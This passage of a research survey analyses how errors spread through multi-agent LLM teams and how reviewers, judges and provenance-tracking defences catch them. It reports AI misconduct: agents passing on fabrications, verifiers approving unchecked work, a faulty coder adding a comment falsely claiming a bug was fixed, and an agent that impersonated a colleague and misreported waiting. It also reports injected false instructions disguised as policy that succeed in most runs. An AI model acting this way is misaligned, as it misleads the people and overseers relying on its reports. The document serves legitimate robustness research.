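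The notice spread at different speeds in different structures. In the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), it moved one agent at a time. In the stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), it reached all the other agents once the hub had adopted it, and in the fully connected teams (AutoGen and Camel), it reached everyone within three steps. Each team had three or four agents, and nearly all of them were affected by the end, so the test can't be used to rank the structures by how much damage they allow. The agents also had little chance to resist, because they couldn't tell from their own work whether a data source had moved.

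In the stars, an error in the hub spread to 100% of the agents in both frameworks, while one in a leaf spread to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. If these rates count all four agents, a leaf that adopts the error brings the rate to 25% by itself, so the leaf must have failed to adopt it in many runs. Perhaps the hub had given it no work. Part of the gap between hub and leaf errors would then come from those runs, not from the hub blocking the error.

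The researchers also argue that late corrections are harder. When the correction came at steps 2, 4 and 6, the team had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work based on the error, respectively. But this number is bound to rise with time. It measures how much work may need redoing, not whether the agents resist the correction.

Another test placed a false claim in an ordinary message, usually an instruction to use a different data source or tool. The claim seldom affected the final result when it was worded plainly, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, where the rate was 46.7%. Similar claims presented as company policy or an urgent security fix succeeded in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32–52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star structure, yet their results differed more than those of a typical chain and a typical fully connected team.

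### Tracing each claim to its origin

As a defence, *From Spark to Fire* adds software between the agents that records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits each message into single claims.
2. A small language model compares them with claims already on record as confirmed. It passes a claim that follows from the record and blocks one that contradicts it.
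3. For all other claims, the operator chooses a mode. The light mode forwards them with a label saying they are unverified. The strict mode checks each one against a knowledge base, and the balanced mode does this only for agents with wide influence, such as a hub.
4. If the software blocks a claim, the sender receives the evidence against it and has to rewrite the message. After a fixed number of attempts, the message goes out without the claim.

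The researchers compared this with three other defences in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the last two columns are averages over runs that ended with a usable, uncorrupted result:

| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of claims, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
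| Record of claims, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Record of claims, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Senders check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter that replaces unsafe messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control over which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The message filter and the control over turns stopped many false claims, but mostly by stopping the work as well. A third of the runs used the plain wording, which seldom succeeded even without a defence. For the two disguised versions, the record kept 86–93% of results free of the claim, while self-checking kept only 6% free. The record was least effective with LangGraph, where it kept 58% of results free in the light mode when the claim was presented as company policy.

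The strict mode used roughly eight times as many tokens as an unprotected team and took five times as long. The unprotected team used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run in a separate test, which measured resource use differently. Going from light to strict mode nearly tripled token use but added only five points of protection.

That separate test also removed parts of the strict mode one at a time. Checking claims without blocking them barely helped. With checking alone, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

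The light mode did well without checking any claim against outside knowledge, so most of its success must have come from comparing claims with the record. The planted claims were probably easy to catch this way, because the tasks specified which data or tools to use and the claims were meant to replace them. A false statement that contradicts nothing on record would get through with a warning label.

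*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gives another reason to record where evidence came from. Its agents each held part of the evidence and had to combine it to work out a fact. After a deceptive agent had left, the honest ones could keep passing its false evidence to each other. A team that counts how many agents support a claim will mistake this repetition for independent support. The paper recommends separating first-hand evidence from repeated evidence.

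*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes a lighter approach. It sends each claim with its source, its evidence and a note on how well supported it is. Agents then better preserved the claim's meaning and origin and made fewer unsupported changes to it. But the software neither verifies nor blocks claims, so a false claim can arrive with its history intact, and the next agent still has to decide whether to believe it.

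## Whether reviewers catch the planted error

Many teams have a reviewer, an agent that checks others' work and accepts, rejects or corrects it. In one experiment, adding review restored nearly all the performance that a team had lost because of a faulty coder. In a larger test, reviewers approved about half of the wrong work they judged. Reviewers tended to do better when they could compare the work with something other than the worker's account of it, such as a patient's record or the result of running the program.

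### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the code task with GPT-3.5. Chains and fully connected systems had lost the most in their ranking, so they used Self-collaboration, a chain of analyst, coder and tester, and Camel, in which a User instructs an Assistant.

The Challenger is a paragraph added to every agent's profile. Before doing its own job, the agent has to judge whether the message it received contains deliberate errors, and reply "safe" or "unsafe". The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message. It reads the conversation so far and the new message, then approves or rewrites the new message.

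The table gives the percentage of the 164 problems that each team solved:

| Team and fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Camel, AutoTransform | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
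| Camel, AutoInject | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a recovery of up to 96.4%, which comes from the second row. The faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, a loss of 32.9 points. With both remedies the team scored 75.0, regaining 31.7 points, or 96.4% of the loss.

That is the best of four results. The same calculation gives 93% for Self-collaboration with AutoInject, but only 55% and 59% for Camel. The paper describes the remedies as restoring nearly all of the loss. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "partial performance", which fits Camel much better.

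Camel may have recovered less because the faulty Assistant also submits the team's code, so a User who spots an error can only ask that same agent to fix it.

Neither remedy was always better. In Self-collaboration, the Inspector worked better against AutoTransform and the Challenger worked better against AutoInject. In Camel, the reverse was true.

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting sound work. The rows without a fault are a rough test of this, and the largest drop there is 1.6 points, about three problems. False alarms therefore did these teams little harm. They may still have been common, since an agent can rewrite a correct program into another correct one.

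Two features of the test probably make the remedies look more effective than they are. Every agent learns from the Challenger's text that a saboteur is on the team, which a real team would not know. An Inspector that rewrites a bad program is in effect a second programmer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt at the problem.

Even without the remedies, the other agents corrected many of the errors. With AutoInject, a single GPT-3.5 agent went from solving 58.4% of the code problems to 15.2%, a much larger drop than the average for the six multi-agent systems. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the multi-agent systems to the normal agents that review and test the faulty agent's work.

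### A misleading comment

In one printed example, a function should return True if a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the code returned False in that case. For instance, it returned False for a deposit of 1 followed by a withdrawal of 2, which brings the balance to −1.

A teammate noticed that line 6 seemed to have a bug. The revised program contained the same wrong line, now with a comment stating that the bug had been corrected. The teammate praised the code, and the team moved on to the next task.

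Huang and colleagues conclude that language models give more weight to natural language than to code, and report that such comments misled all six systems. The comment also answered the teammate's question about whether the bug was gone, and checking that answer would have meant working through the code again. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the trick works, so the example shows a weakness without measuring it. AutoTransform's faulty agents exploit the same weakness.

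### How often reviewers approve wrong work

In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers approve work that fails a fixed set of tests. This May 2026 experiment involved the agents' own mistakes, mostly on programming and data tasks, rather than planted errors.

Each team has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier, and the operating system enforces the division between them:

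- The Planner reads the full requirements but can't change files or run commands.
- The Executor changes files and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and whatever the Planner passes on.
- The Verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs. It can't change files or run anything, and it gives the final verdict.

The researchers assigned three small models to the three roles in all 27 possible ways. Each team did 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. A fixed program graded the work separately, so the researchers could compare every verdict with the grade.

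| Verifier's model | Runs with a verdict | Wrong work accepted | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 of 675 | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 of 675 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 of 675 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| All three | 1,083 of 2,025 | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The false-accept rate of 49.4% covers only runs that ended with a verdict. In the other 942 runs, the Verifier gave no verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished reviews. The stricter count includes all 942 as wrong work that the Verifier rejected. This leaves the 384 wrong acceptances unchanged but raises the denominator from 778 to 1,720, so the rate falls to 22.3%.

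The share of wrong work that gets through depends on what a team does when no verdict arrives. It is 22.3% if the team holds the work back and (384 + 942) / 1,720, or 77%, if the team delivers it anyway. Some of the 942 runs may have contained sound work, which would change both figures slightly. The 49.4% figure is a better measure of the Verifiers' judgment.

Even that figure depends on how many verdicts each model gave. GPT-5.4 Mini, the most accurate Verifier, gave about half the verdicts. If each model counted equally, the average false-accept rate would be 58%.

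An approval was therefore weak evidence that the work was correct. Of the 1,083 pieces of work, 28% were correct, compared with 43% of the 669 that the Verifiers approved. A rejection was far more informative, since 394 of the 414 rejected pieces were wrong.

The grading program could be wrong, so the researchers audited the tasks, for example by confirming that a known solution passes. On the tasks that remained after the audit, the Verifiers still accepted 38.7% of the wrong work.

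Kim and colleagues read through the 384 wrong approvals and found three recurring patterns:

- Optimistic verdicts, in which the Verifier approves without looking at the Executor's evidence. Haiku 4.5 did this most often.
- Echo verdicts, in which the Verifier repeats the Executor's claim to have finished without checking it against the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash.
- Rewrites, in which the Verifier tries to change the code when it should be judging it.

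The echo verdicts closely resemble the misleading comment case, because in both the reviewer relies on the worker's report instead of checking the work itself.

The third pattern depends on how strictly a team separates its roles. In another test, the researchers compared enforced roles with roles set only in the prompts. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompt prohibited it, and 72 times when the operating system blocked them. Teams solved nearly the same share of tasks, 42.7% and 40.5%, so the solve rate didn't show that some Verifiers had been doing another agent's job.

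Human reviewers did not do obviously better. In 11 sessions, teams of three people worked under the same rules, and the human Verifier approved the work every time. No session's work passed every test, though half of the sessions passed at least 83% of the checks. The grading software could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so some of the work may have been better than its grade.

### When a reviewer lowers the score

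On a separate set of 155 tasks, a team running entirely on Gemini-3 Flash scored 5.5 points higher without its Verifier. The score is the share of checks that the work passes, so partial success counts.

To find out where teams help, Kim and colleagues sorted these tasks into fifths by how well a single agent with full access had done. In the fifth where the single agent did worst, the full team scored 15.7 points higher. In the next fifth, the team scored 8.8 points higher, and in the other three it scored 7 to 10 points lower.

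Their explanation is that a struggling agent gains more from the Planner's guidance than it loses to the Verifier's errors. On an easier task, the Executor's work is often nearly right already, so a reviewer can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse. They attribute the loss to "Verifier edits", but the Verifier couldn't write to the files, so the damage must have come from changes it asked the Executor to make.

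One such case involved a real bug in Django, a web framework. The Executor had written a patch that would have raised its score. The Verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the Executor overdid the change and broke a test that had passed before. The full team scored 0.25, while the same team without a Verifier scored 0.33.

Sorting the tasks by the single agent's score exaggerates the pattern somewhat. That score is partly luck, and the tasks where the agent did best include those where it was lucky. A second attempt would tend to score lower on those tasks and higher on the ones where the agent did worst, even without a reviewer. Using one set of single-agent runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with the team would remove this effect.

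The loss of 5.5 points also comes from the worst Verifier of the three models. In a comparison of 13 models on 90 tasks, seven solved more tasks with a Verifier than without, five solved fewer, and one solved the same number. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of them, solved 37.8% with a Verifier and 33.3% without. Gemini-3 Flash solved 25.6% with a Verifier and 27.8% without. These differences are two to four tasks, so they don't establish that reviewing helps strong models, but the results count against the idea that it generally hurts.

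### Judges of clinical actions

A planted fault, unlike a naturally occurring one, leaves the experimenter with a correct copy of the same work, which makes it a cleaner test of a reviewer. In November 2026, Ghafouri used this method in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* on agents that read and write patients' records in a simulated hospital system.

Ghafouri began with 193 correct runs, some from agents and some from scripts based on the reference solutions. Ghafouri altered copies of these to make 416 faulty runs, each with a single error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately, deciding whether each was unsafe.

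The main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. A judge that flags 80% of the faulty runs and 10% of the correct ones scores 0.70. A judge that flags every run scores 0, because its flags don't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

The judges saw different amounts of evidence. These are averages over the six, all with instructions to check each step:

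| What the judge sees | Score when the fault leaves the final answer unchanged | Score when the fault changes the answer | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. If an agent skips a required blood test but reports the same answer, the judge gets exactly the same text as it would from a correct run. More surprisingly, the judges flagged more than half of the correct runs, with almost no evidence to base this on.

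With the full evidence, the average judge caught 84% of the faults, and a majority of the six judges caught 87%. Ghafouri compared the judges with a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that can read the whole record and check, for example, that the agent looked up the required test before placing an order.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by the checker | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges |
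|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| False value reported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
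| All | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The checker and the judges' majority together caught 97% of the faults. The judges nearly always catch wrong codes, for which the checker has no rule, and wrong units, most of which the checker misses. The judges are weaker on missing steps, which a program can find by going down a list. For every type of error except false values, one of the two caught all the cases, so the dozen or so faults that got past both must be false values.

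False reported values were hard to catch even for judges that could see the true value in the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that judges gave for a verdict of "safe". In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but approved the run anyway. The agent's own reasoning lowered the score on this type of error by 0.18. A false value may look more credible in a fluent explanation.

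Training a judge on medical text didn't help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 model, did worse overall than the ordinary version of the same size. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

The judges raised false alarms on 1% to 14% of correct runs, and those that caught the most faults also raised the most false alarms. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss caught 96% of faults with 14% false alarms, while the 20-billion version caught 71% with 1%. Pooling the six judges gave a score of about 0.85. If that score is for the majority vote that caught 87% of faults, the vote's false-alarm rate was about 2%.

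The study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add. Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so none of them could trigger a false alarm.

When faults are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 100 runs in 10,000 are faulty, and a judge catches 85% of them and flags 3% of the rest, roughly the figures for Gemma 3. It raises 85 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so about 22% of its alarms are correct. Ghafouri's calculation from unrounded figures gives 25%.

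### A checker for research claims

A fixed program beat judges more clearly in a test of research claims. In *From Prose to Properties* (October 2026), He, Liu and Chen built a tool that turns a paper's claim into an exact rule and tests the rule against the paper's own tables. They then planted 553 faults in reported tables.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 553 of 553 | 100% |
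| Language model | 342 of 553 | 62% |
| Language model with a calculator | 319 of 553 | 58% |

The checker raised no false alarms on 19 valid tables, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A checker that wrongly flags 15% of valid tables would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 19. The language models took nine to ten times as long per check.

One claim in the study is that one measure predicts a model's accuracy better than another on four named sets of images. The paper's table also includes a fifth set, which the claim explicitly excludes and on which the order reverses. A reviewer who compared all five rows would wrongly call the claim false, so the rule has to specify the two columns to compare and the four rows that count. A calculator doesn't supply that information, which may be why it didn't help.

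The perfect score applies only to claims that somebody has already put into this form. He and colleagues examined 243 claims from 33 papers and research records, and could put 54 into this form and connect the rule to evidence. The checker returned a verdict on 40 of those, and eight contradicted their evidence. Two of the eight were errors in published papers, confirmed by their authors. Four others came from mistakes in converting a paper into the tool's format. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, since the checker can't distinguish a wrong claim from a wrongly copied table.

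### Reading the work or testing it

The best evidence that reviewers need something to check against comes from Ghafouri, who gave the same judges the same runs with different amounts of information. When the judges could also see the record system's replies to the agent's actions, false alarms fell from 39% to 7%. The score for false values rose by 0.64, because without the replies, a judge can't compare the reported value with the true one.

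A team can also get independent information by running the work, but a tool catches only the kinds of error it tests for. Self-collaboration's compiler caught planted syntax errors but could not detect errors of meaning.

Huang and colleagues also had Camel write a Snake game. When AutoInject altered the Assistant's messages, the finished program lacked the command that starts the graphics library and would not run. Launching the game once would have exposed the fault, but Camel's User does not run the program; it only exchanges messages with the Assistant. When AutoTransform made the Assistant faulty, the game started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow sent it upwards, and somebody would have had to play the game to notice these faults.

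The Verifiers in TeamBench could read test logs but not run tests, so they depended on the Executor to choose good tests. The Executor had never seen the full requirements. In the delivery-charge example, a Verifier like this could miss the error if the Executor had not tested an order of exactly 50 euros.

Kim and colleagues didn't test a Verifier that could run commands, so their results don't show whether this restriction explains the 49.4%. On five tasks, they did give such tools to another agent before the Executor began its work. An agent that could run an analysis program, such as one that searches for insecure components, raised the team's average score from 44.9% to 60.6%. This supports the value of tools in a team, but doesn't directly show that they would help the reviewer.

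### Two reviewers

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way to make up for a poor first one. Suppose each of two reviewers passes half of all errors, and the team delivers only work that both approve. Of 100 errors, the first reviewer passes 50.

- If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it passes half of those 50. Then 25 errors get through, or 0.5 × 0.5 = a quarter.
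- If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes, it passes all 50. Half of the errors still get through, and the second review has achieved nothing.

Real pairs of reviewers lie between these extremes. If the first reviewer misses 50 of 100 planted errors and the second passes 40 of those 50, 40% get through. A second reviewer's value therefore depends on how often it accepts errors that the first one missed, and its overall false-accept rate is a poor guide to that.

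Ghafouri's best single judge scored 0.81, and all six judges together scored only about 0.85. If each judge had independently caught 84% of the faults, and all faults had been equally hard, a majority of at least four would have caught 94% of them. The majority actually caught 87%, mainly because the judges found the same type of error difficult.

The majority vote caught 35% of the false values, while the average judge caught 49%. Voting makes results worse when each voter is usually wrong, though it helps when each is usually right.

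A team could reject the work whenever any reviewer objects, as in the example of two reviewers above. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 6.6% of sound work, as in TeamBench, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.934² = 12.8% of it.

Reviewers also stop being independent once one sees another's verdict. Kim and colleagues had three models judge the same 285 runs twice, once with the grading program's verdict in the prompt and once without. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.74 when they saw the verdict and 0.07 when they didn't. Gemini-3 Flash approved 15% of the runs with the verdict and 53% without it. A second reviewer that reads the first one's approval would probably add much less than an independent reviewer would.

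### When the reviewer is the faulty agent

Huang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Ghafouri, and He and colleagues did not run a good experiment on this question. A good one would make only the reviewer faulty, and count both the wrong work it approves and the correct work it spoils.

The nearest result comes from AgentVerse, in which a Critic checks the solution that a Solver proposes. Huang and colleagues ran it on the 50 arithmetic questions with one and then two faulty agents:

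| Faulty agents | AutoInject | AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20% | 16% |
| Solver and Critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and Planner | 12% | 2% |

Without a fault, the team answered 28% of the questions correctly. When the Critic was faulty as well as the Solver, the team got three fewer questions right with AutoInject and one fewer with AutoTransform. A faulty Planner did more harm, probably because its plan shapes everything that follows. Because the Solver was faulty in every row of the table, a faulty Critic could do little except let wrong solutions pass, and the table doesn't show how often it would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

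Camel's faulty User and Table-Critic's over-trusting judge don't answer the question either. The User gives orders as well as checking the work, and the judge was faulty only in that it followed a bad instruction.

The harm a faulty reviewer can do depends largely on its powers. Suppose a worker gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and a normal reviewer catches half of these, so the team delivers 10 wrong results. A faulty reviewer that approves everything raises this to 20, the same as with no reviewer. A faulty reviewer that may rewrite the work, like the Inspector, could make all 100 wrong. A judge that gives the team's final answer is just as dangerous, because no other agent checks its answer.

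TeamBench's Verifier can't edit files, so it can't rewrite the work directly. It can still request harmful changes, as the Verifier in the Django case did even though it had no planted fault. An Executor would have some defence against a bad reviewer if it could rerun the old tests after each requested change and refuse any change that breaks them.

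## Whether errors that arise by themselves spread in the same way

Most of the experiments so far used errors that researchers had planted, whereas a team in ordinary use makes its own. TeamBench is an exception, since its reviewers judged the agents' own mistakes. One finding of the planted-error experiments is well supported by logs of real failures, which show that agents often pass on an error even when they have the evidence against it. The logs don't show which structure contains errors best. The figure most often quoted on that question, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, does not measure how errors spread.

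### How natural errors differ from planted ones

Researchers who plant an error know where it started and don't have to work that out from the log, as they would after a natural failure. The reason *From Spark to Fire* gives for planting errors is that using the same error every time separates the effect of the topology from the randomness of how errors arise. But a planted error may be unlike the ones a team would make by itself. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) notes that other researchers have begun to question whether fault-injection tests are valid evidence.

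Planted errors range from very crude to barely visible. Chataigner and colleagues used open stereotypes, while Yu and colleagues, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked for a "minimal fluent edit". A small edit can be hard to spot, but the rest of the text may still contradict it. When an agent makes its own mistake, it usually builds the rest of its message on that mistake, so the message is consistent. Other natural errors are cruder than anything a careful experimenter would plant, such as a web request containing "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of an actual key.

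The faulty agents in *NetSafe* and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* were instructed to defend a false answer. An agent that errs by itself may hold on to its error without being told to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

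Natural errors also recur differently from planted ones. AutoInject can corrupt every message, while Chataigner and colleagues replaced a response only once. A natural error recurs as long as its cause remains, for example in a plan that the agents keep following, but a random slip may disappear on a second attempt.

Agents that run on the same model may share a weakness, so an error that arises by itself in one is more likely to appear in the others. An error planted in one agent's input does not itself make its teammates faulty, and in controlled runs it did far less damage than the same kind of error in a source they all read.

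Task difficulty matters even if the agents' errors are otherwise independent. Researchers often plant errors in tasks that the team can solve, whereas natural errors are concentrated in hard tasks, where the other agents are also likely to fail. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each agent gets 5% of the easy questions wrong and 60% of the hard ones.

- If a researcher plants an error in one agent on a random question, the other two are both right with probability (0.95² + 0.4²) / 2 = 53%.
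- One agent's natural errors number 2.5 on easy questions and 30 on hard ones, on average. When it makes one, the other two are both right with probability (2.5 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.4²) / 32.5 = 22%.

An experiment with planted errors would therefore make this team look much better at correcting mistakes than it is.

### Five architectures without a planted error

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, without planting any errors. The first version, from December 2025, covered four sets of tasks, and the current one covers six: web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for the last two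 sets of tasks, so the study has 260 combinations of model, architecture and task set. All five architectures used the same prompts and tools and had matched total computing budgets.

- Independent: three agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three agents and reviews their work, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
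- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages among themselves.

The current version defines two error amplification factors. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level factor is meant to measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, and the researchers estimate it from the tokens in the logs. The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams are trace-level factors.

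| Architecture | Tasks solved | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The task-level factors here are calculated from the average success rates. For independent agents, the factor is (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, but with these averages only the factor for independent agents falls within it.

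### What 17.2 does not mean

The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team of independent agents that failed every task would have failed only 1 / 0.534 = 1.87 times as often. Independent agents therefore could not have failed 17 times as often as the single agent.

The same paper reports that their factual error rate rose by 4.6%, not 17-fold, while architectures with some form of checking reduced it by 22.7% on average.

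The factor of 17 can't describe an error passing from agent to agent either, since independent agents exchange no messages. For the same reason, it's hard to reconcile with its definition as extra work caused by coordination failures. Kim and colleagues report that such failures made up 0% of errors among independent agents, yet these agents have by far the highest factor. Independent agents also used only 58% more turns than a single agent. The paper's section on error dynamics gives the factors without a formula, so it's unclear what was multiplied by 17.

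Teams with a lower trace-level factor didn't always solve more tasks, since the decentralised team had the second-highest factor and solved the most. In the paper's statistical model, the factor by itself did not significantly predict success, and the researchers conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between architectures better than error propagation does. The paper also gives each architecture a single factor for all six sets of tasks, so it can't show whether errors spread more on some tasks than on others.

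Part of the confusion comes from the first version's abstract, which says that independent agents "amplify errors" 17.2 times through "unchecked propagation". InfoQ (2026) repeated the claim. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a theorem that defines amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. Under that theorem, if three agents each fail their part of a task with probability 0.1 and one failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. The ratio can never exceed the number of agents, and the independent teams had three.

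The success rates are more informative, but they depend on much besides the spread of errors. On the Minecraft tasks, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, centralised teams 28.2% and independent ones 17.0%. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft. Such a team can run out of budget even if no error spreads.

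The benefit of an orchestrator also varied. On command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19% worse than a single agent in relative terms, while independent agents did 2% better. The aggregator for the independent agents doesn't compare their three outputs or take a majority vote, so two right answers can't override a wrong one.

### Tracing 95 real failures

Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems for the origin of errors. Most tasks were questions that required research on the web or in files. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts for each question.

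For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure. The most common was a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by a fabrication, meaning a fact or result that an agent asserted without having observed it (25 runs). On the research questions, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure. In 41 of these runs, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, for a total of 60 runs (88% of the 68). One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

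These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, agents see evidence that contradicts an error. They act on it in 800 runs, 790 of which succeed, and ignore it in the other 200, which all fail. Agents would then have ignored the evidence in 95% of the 210 failures, but in only 20% of all runs.

The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the researchers have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. It read each run to the end before recording anything, and evidence is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. As a partial check, the researchers compared the step where Claude placed the error's origin with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive in each of the 88 research runs. The two steps were at most one apart in 52 runs. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later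 in 11.

The agents may not have caused all of the failures. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. If the run had continued, an earlier error might not have mattered.

### Five origins of a failed verification

Claude also labelled each run with the symptoms of its failure, choosing from an existing list. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, but the errors that reached the verifier had five different kinds of origin:

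| Origin | Runs | What happened before the check | What the verifier needed to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | An agent chose badly despite adequate information | The evidence for the choice, without repeating the same reasoning |
| Fabrication | 16 | An agent asserted something it had not observed | The source of the claim |
| Faulty handover | 6 | The agents received a garbled or different task | The user's original request |
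| Misread observation | 4 | An agent misread or dropped information it had received | The original observation |
| Defective brief | 2 | The task description was wrong from the start | Information from outside the brief |

The same instruction to "check the work" would therefore be inadequate for many of these runs, because a verifier could confirm every step of a solution and still miss that the team had solved the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. They didn't rerun any with such a reviewer, so 70 is an estimate of how many runs had a visible error, and a reviewer might not have noticed all of them.

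An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The team responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never removed the error completely. It typically changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the error in 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule again.

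### A chain in which errors seemed to fade

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors that nobody planted shrink as they pass down a chain of agents. Chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten topics, and each agent read the question and all earlier answers before giving its own. In chains of three, the average hallucination score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

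The main experiment can't show that the chain caused the fall in scores. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches that of the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches that of the third agents. GPT-5.3 must therefore always have gone first and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the fall could simply reflect the change of model. In a smaller comparison that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better), compared with 0.418 for GPT-5.3 in first place, which suggests that going later does help somewhat.

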